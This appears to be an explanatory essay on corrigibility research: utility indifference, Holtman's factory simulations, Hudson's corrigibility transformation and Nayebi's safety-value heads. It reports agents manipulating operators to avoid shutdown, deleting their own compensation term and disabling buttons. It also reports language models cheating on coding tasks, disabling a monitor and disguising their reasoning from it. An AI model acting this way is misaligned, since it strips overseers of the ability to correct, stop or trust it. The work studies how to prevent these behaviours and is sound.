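Once someone has named the missing goal, the agent needs a rule for making room for it, which Bayes' rule can't do. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the new possibilities take probability from all the old ones in proportion. For any two old events E and F,

P_new(E) / P_new(F) = P_old(E) / P_old(F)

Suppose an agent assigns a 60% probability to its operators wanting paperclips and 40% to staples, and then learns that they might want thumbtacks. If it gives thumbtacks 20%, paperclips fall to 48% and staples to 32%, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 2. If the agent instead learns that one possibility should be split into several, those share the original probability. Dividing staples into steel and copper therefore leaves the total probability of staples unchanged, whereas a prior that treats every item on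 the list equally would raise it.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from three assumptions about choice. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility at each stage, and that discovering new outcomes doesn't change its attitude to gambles over familiar ones. They also assume that the discovery doesn't change its preference between two options that differ only in what they yield in the old possibilities.

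A designer can't derive the 20% from the rule. Karni and Vierø reply that priors can't be derived from ordinary Bayesian theory either. That is fair, but the designer still lacks the most important number. The designer also lacks the value of thumbtacks relative to staples, and without it a probability of 20% has no definite effect on what the agent does.

Keeping the old odds can also be a mistake. The factory agent with no notion of noise watched its manager always pick the quieter plan, and reached odds of about 2,700 to one that she wants paperclips rather than being indifferent to them. Once the agent is told about noise, those odds should collapse, because her choices are what one would expect from a person who wants quiet and doesn't care about paperclips. A rule that preserves the old odds leaves the agent convinced that she wants paperclips, and perhaps quiet as well.

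In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson study how beliefs should change when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities. In a summary on Stockholm University's website, they reject preserving old probability ratios as a general principle and defend a narrower one. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) adds that becoming aware of a possibility can itself be informative. An operator who suddenly brings up noise probably has a reason.

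The problem depends partly on how the agent classifies the new goal. If the agent adds "she only wants quiet" as a third hypothesis alongside the old two, the new hypothesis can become more probable than either without changing the odds between them. If the agent treats it as a special case of "she doesn't care about paperclips", the old odds limit its probability. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, accordingly separates two steps, first revising the list of possibilities and then extending the probabilities to the revised list.

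An agent that keeps its records can use a simpler method: add the new goal to the prior it had before watching the manager, then go through the evidence again. Suppose it gives the new goal, quiet, a prior probability of 10% and the two old goals 45% each, and expects someone who wants quiet to pick the quieter plan 80% of the time. After 12 typical days of old records, the probability of quiet rises to about 97%. The robot that goes back to an unexplained push does the same on a small scale.

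### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesian methods try to choose well without finding the missing hypothesis. They distinguish uncertainty to which the agent can attach probabilities from "Knightian" uncertainty, to which it can't. For the second kind the agent keeps a set M of probability distributions, gives them no weights, and chooses the policy π with the highest

min over μ in M of E_μ[f | π]

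where f is the reward. The full theory stores each distribution with a scale λ and an offset b, and values it at λE_μ[f] + b. When an observation rules out some futures, the agent adds what it would have earned in them to b. For example, if it planned to earn 10 on heads and 4 on tails of a fair coin and then sees heads, b rises by ½ × 4 = 2. This bookkeeping keeps the agent from abandoning, halfway through, a plan that was best at the start.

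*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working version for simple problems. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism can change both probabilities each time. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first lever keeps paying more, because the mechanism could lower that lever's probability to 0.3 once the agent switches. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull the second lever, so the two agents differ in how much their choices depend on the prior.

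Another experiment adds a trap to a choice between two levers. One lever gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, pulling the better lever also sometimes loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent has no prior for whether its world is risky. The experiment measures regret against the best policy for an agent that knows which world it is in.

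| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

With a good prior, the Bayesian agent does as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds and far better in safe ones. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution helps only when the prior is badly wrong, and even then, the designers had already thought of the trap and put it in the agent's set.

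In these experiments the environment is unknown, but the agent has its reward function from the start, as does the learner that Kosoy and Pathak study. One could turn an unknown goal into an unknown environment by letting a hidden fact about the operators determine how each outcome scores. The agent would then plan for the worst goal in its set, much like the robot that avoided lava in inverse reward design, but this would not add any goal that the set lacked. If the hidden fact could be anything, every outcome would score zero under some goal, so every action would have the same worst case, and the agent would have no reason to prefer sparing the staple factory to burning it down. A designer would have to write useful hypotheses that lie between these extremes, such as "whatever the operators want next, they want the factory standing".

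## Can an agent accept new goals without listing them in advance?

Operators can install a goal nobody had thought of if the agent lets them. Several designs therefore leave future goals unspecified and try to remove the agent's reasons for resisting an edit. Armstrong's option C helps the present goal slightly but ruins the next one, so it is a good test of whether these designs also protect what the next goal will need.

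### Compensating the agent for an edit

The oldest of these designs is utility indifference. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) describes an AI wired to explosives, with a person holding the detonator. An AI that planned to turn against people would normally disable the detonator first. If it were indifferent to being blown up, it would have no reason to do so, and people could still destroy it.

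The method takes an event X, such as the explosion, and changes the utility of every world in which X happens:

v(world) = u(world) − U(X happens) + U(X doesn't happen)

Here u is the original utility function, and each U is the average of u over worlds with the same history up to X. Subtracting the first average and adding the second makes both outcomes equally good on average. The designer needs access to u but doesn't have to understand it. Armstrong proves that, before X, the agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of X.

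Soares and colleagues worked out what happens if the compensation for shutting down is wrong. Suppose an agent expects 100 points if nobody presses its shutdown button, and there is a 50% chance of a press. It can talk its programmers out of pressing, which cuts the chance to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Either way, it then expects only 90 points if nobody presses. If shutting down earns less than 77.5 points, talking them out of it is better for the agent than leaving them alone. If it earns more than 102.5, provoking them is better. Awarding exactly 100 points for shutting down, the most the agent could earn without a press, removes both incentives, however few points the agent gives up by manipulating them.

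In Armstrong's version for changes of goal, an agent whose goal is changed from paperclips to staples receives compensation equal to the best paperclip score it could have expected without the change, minus the best staple score it can expect afterward. The table applies this formula to the four investment options from Armstrong's example.

| Option | Staple utility after the edit | Compensation | Total after the edit | Total if no edit comes |
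|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: locked paperclip shares | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B: tradable shares | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| C: ruins staples | −1,000,000 | 1,000,101 | 101 | 101 |
| D: ruins staples but keeps choices open | −999,000 | 999,101 | 101 | 101 |

The compensation rises by exactly as much as the staple score falls, so the agent picks C or D. Arbital's *Utility indifference* credits this argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein and concludes that such an agent behaves as if the first goal were its whole utility function.

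Armstrong's theorem implies this, although the 2010 report doesn't state it. If the agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of an edit, then even at 99.9999% it acts as it would at zero, like an ordinary paperclip maximiser.

Indifference does improve one choice. Unlike an ordinary paperclip maximiser that expects an edit, the indifferent agent scores A and B equally, so it has no reason to lock in its investments.

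### Putting the next goal back

Giving the two goals fixed weights is one way to make the agent care about staples again. In a variant that Arbital describes, the agent gives 75% weight to the first goal in worlds where nobody presses the button and 25% to the second goal in worlds where someone does, however likely a press actually is. Option C then lowers the agent's score by about 250,000 points, so the agent rejects it.

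But this agent acts as though the chance of a button press were fixed at 25%. It could exploit this by buying a lottery ticket and committing to press the button if the ticket loses. The ticket has then won in every world where the button isn't pressed, so the agent behaves as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found a better repair by simulating an agent that runs a car factory. At each step, the agent can make ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points after that. An electric car always earns 1. Without compensation, the agent diverts some of its capacity to lobbying for a later button press. With compensation, it stops lobbying but also stops preparing for the button press. In one run, it interrupted production just before the button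 was pressed to build a faster petrol line that it never used.

In another run, an outside process was going to disable electric production at step ten. The agent could have prevented this at step three by making one fewer petrol car, which would have lost it 2 points. It didn't, so after the press it made electric cars for three steps and then stood idle.

Holtman's solution is a penalty of 10,000 points for any state from which an agent with the next reward function could earn less than 5 points. With this penalty, the agent gave up the petrol car and kept electric production going. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90% of the compensation. The agent then partly considered what would happen after the press, but it also began to lobby a little again.

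An agent with Holtman's penalty would refuse option C if the next reward function were about staples. But the designer has to build that function into the agent from the start. Holtman doesn't consider operators who install some other goal, but the formula implies that a penalty based on staples would not protect a thumbtack factory. Even for staples, it would allow any loss that left 5 points attainable.

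The simulations also show that small gains can defeat compensation. An offer of six extra petrol cars was enough to make the agent delete its own compensation term. The agent would also disable the button if doing so raised car production by 1%, which is the same weakness that Carey found. Holtman recommends designing the button so that disabling it uses a lot of resources.

### The corrigibility transformation, line by line

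Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, first posted in October 2025 and revised in August 2026 for the machine-learning conference ICML, takes the surprising step of letting the agent refuse any edit for free. Its algorithm turns an existing goal into a new one as follows:

1. Start with an environment, a goal consisting of a reward function R and a discount factor γ, and a small bonus δ.
2. Add a choice to every action: the agent either refuses or accepts any update that arrives while it carries out the action. Write a₀ for action a with refusal and a₁ for the same action with acceptance.
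3. Set the new discount factor to zero, so that the agent cares only about the reward for its present action.
4. Work out the best policy for the original goal.
5. When estimating the value of an action, assume that the agent will follow that policy afterwards.
6. Reward the agent with R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ if it accepts updates, and with Q(s, a₀) alone if it refuses. Q(s, a₀) is the total discounted reward, by the original goal, that the agent could expect from taking action a in state s and refusing updates.
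7. Pay this reward as soon as the agent has chosen, before it carries out the action.
8. Return the new reward function and discount factor as the agent's goal.

In Hudson's main example, an agent has to cross a tile that may send a shutdown request. It can go straight to its target or first detour to a button that blocks such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 20 points, the detour route is worth 16, the tile sends a request 90% of the time, and δ is 8.

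| Choice | Value by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 20 | 20 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 2 | 28 |
| Block requests first, refuse shutdown | 16 | 16 |
| Block requests first, accept shutdown | 16 | 24 |

The agent can refuse without losing any reward, so it has no reason to give up reward by taking a detour. Its reward is calculated as if it had refused, so actually refusing gains it nothing, and the bonus makes accepting the better choice. The agent gets the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

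Line 7 deals with another weakness of indifference. In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum post about the method, Hudson objects that compensating an agent for shutdown gives it a strong incentive to manipulate its own beliefs. Under the transformation, the agent receives its reward before its action could change any belief.

### The theorem and its conditions

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if requested updates never took effect. The main theorem has two parts. First, the transformation turns every "basic" goal into a corrigible one. A goal is basic if its rewards don't depend on which goal the agent has, so "make paperclips" is basic but "remain a paperclip maximiser" isn't. Second, until the first update request, the transformed agent achieves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues it directly.

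The second part requires that two agents with different goals cause the same outcomes when they take the same action, apart from some chance that an update fails. This would not hold if people treated an agent differently after seeing its goal. Hudson expects such differences to favour the transformed agent, because people would probably cooperate more readily with it.

The method also requires that blocking an update reduce the agent's reward. Otherwise, the agent earns the same reward whether it cuts off the operators' messages or leaves them alone. An agent may also block updates by accident while doing something else that earns reward. An extended version covers new agents that the agent builds. It lets the agent refuse updates to all of them and penalises it for building any that lack the same property. This version assumes a known list of the actions that would create such agents.

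The theory assumes an agent that follows causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. A commenter on *Defining corrigible and useful goals* objected that language models can follow other decision theories, and that estimating Q requires long training, during which the agent can still refuse updates. Hudson replied that developers could train for causal reasoning, but doubted that this would be robust. Hudson added that starting from a pretrained model could shorten the risky period.

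### What happened in the tests

Hudson trained small neural networks in two grid worlds. The first was a version of the shutdown example, with 64 training runs for each method. When the tile for legitimate shutdown requests was active, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one setting and 92% in another. This is about the maximum possible, since the tile sent a request only 90% of the time. No other method reached 10%. Simply making agents unable to refuse didn't work, because they learned to press the blocking button in 62.5% and 80% of runs.

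In the second world, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents refused about 95% of updates. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly avoided the supervised fruit. The transformed agents accepted between 95% and 98% of updates, depending on how much fruit there was. A large reward for being updated worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

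The third experiment used three language models and 64 programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt said that a monitor would read their reasoning and that their code wouldn't run if the monitor caught them planning to cheat.

| | Ordinary goal, monitor can't be disabled | Ordinary goal, monitor can be disabled | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
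| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

These figures are weaker evidence than the grid-world results, because nobody trained the models on the new reward. The prompt for the transformed goal included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". The fall from 73% to 1% may therefore show mainly that models follow instructions. The fall in disguised reasoning is harder to interpret, because only the ordinary prompts included an instruction not to get caught. Hudson expects that using the transformation in training would make the behaviour more robust.

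### What the transformed agent does with option C

If the agent refuses updates, option C is worth 101 paperclips and options A and B are worth 100. With a bonus of 8, accepting updates earns 109 under C and 108 under A or B. The transformed agent therefore chooses C, ruins Staples United, and then accepts its new goal. Raising the bonus doesn't help, because the agent gets the same bonus with every option.

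Hudson acknowledges that "significant damage may be done" before anyone can request an update, and points to work on conservative agents, including attainable utility preservation. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* goes further, calling safe exploration and reversibility "mostly orthogonal to corrigibility", so researchers can work on them separately.

That division of labour is fair, but Hudson's definition of corrigibility limits how the two can be combined, which neither text mentions. Suppose an agent spares the staple factory only so that it can use the factory after the edit. If the edit never took effect, the agent would lose that reason and its best action would change, so its goal isn't corrigible under the definition. A corrigible agent can protect the factory only if its present goal already gives the factory some value. Armstrong's theorem has the same consequence for indifferent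 agents, and Holtman's penalty works because it applies whether or not the button will be pressed.

### Ranking deference above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent such values explicitly. The agent has five utilities, which Nayebi calls heads, in order of weight:

1. Deference gives +1 for waiting for human approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
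2. Switch access penalises any change in the chance that the off-switch works.
3. Truthfulness gives +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact penalises changes to a set of auxiliary utilities.
5. Usefulness is the score on the actual task.

The agent maximises the weighted sum, and the gaps between the weights must be large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a safety violation. If task scores run from −1 to 1 and the smallest impact penalty is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. In a one-round off-switch game, an agent following the best policy for such weights always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimises impact, and only then considers the task.

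The margins matter if the agent has to learn these utilities from data. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and this limit grows in proportion to the errors in learning and planning. With the weights above and a combined error of 0.01, the limit is 11%. Larger gaps between the weights would lower it.

Faced with option C, this agent would propose it and wait. Operators who understood the consequences could say no, which is a real advantage over the indifferent agent and the transformed one. But operators who don't yet want staples may see nothing wrong with the plan. In that case, protection depends on the low-impact head, whose penalty is

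(1/k) × Σ |E[uᵢ if the agent does nothing] − E[uᵢ after its action]|

where u₁ to u_k are the auxiliary utilities. The 2026 version gives two examples. One is the probability that something in the environment could switch the agent off within a few steps, and the other is whether the agent's five utilities and their weights are unchanged. Destroying Staples United affects neither, so if these were the only two, the penalty would be zero.

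Adding a third auxiliary utility, worth 1 if someone can still make staples and 0 if nobody can, would give option C a penalty of 1/3. The agent would lose 7 points after multiplying by the weight of 21, more than the 2 points it could gain on the task. It would then refuse the plan, but only because the designer had thought of staples.

In the 2025 version, Nayebi states that the proofs need no specific auxiliary utilities, only ones that differ from the other heads. This is true of the theorem, which guarantees that the best policy has the lowest possible penalty. But the proofs don't establish whether a low penalty protects any particular future goal, which depends on the set of auxiliary utilities. Nayebi also argues for giving the agent few values, because alignment becomes intractable as the number of objectives grows, whereas protecting goals that nobody has thought of seems to call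 for a longer list.

The second auxiliary utility makes the design awkward for edits. Nayebi includes it to discourage the agent from changing its own values or getting people to change them. The agent isn't penalized for an edit that operators make by themselves, because the baseline includes whatever people would do while the agent does nothing. But if the operators need the agent's help to install a new goal, helping them counts as impact. The design is better suited to an agent that must accept being switched off than to one whose operators regularly give it new goals.

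### Accepting an edit and preserving what it needs

Nayebi proves that in the one-round game an agent can be corrigible without benefiting people, or benefit them without being corrigible. Accepting a new goal is similarly independent of preserving the means to achieve it. The transformed agent accepts the goal of making staples but leaves no resources for pursuing it, while an agent that refuses the goal might still keep the staple factory in perfect condition.

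A designer can aim for both by choosing which basic goal to transform, since Hudson's method works on any basic goal, including one that already gives other goals some weight. Suppose the original goal puts a weight of 0.001 on staples and 0.999 on paperclips. If the agent refuses updates, options A and B are each worth 99.9 and option C is worth about −899. After the transformation, the agent rejects C, has no reason to prefer locked shares to tradable ones, and still accepts the edit. It passes the test without a forecast of when the edit will come.

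The list of goals is still necessary, but the transformation makes mistakes in it easier to correct. It removes the agent's reason to resist new goals, which uncertainty among the listed goals alone does not do. Operators who realise that they left out a goal about thumbtacks can then add it through a designated channel, though this will be too late if the agent has already destroyed the thumbtack factory.
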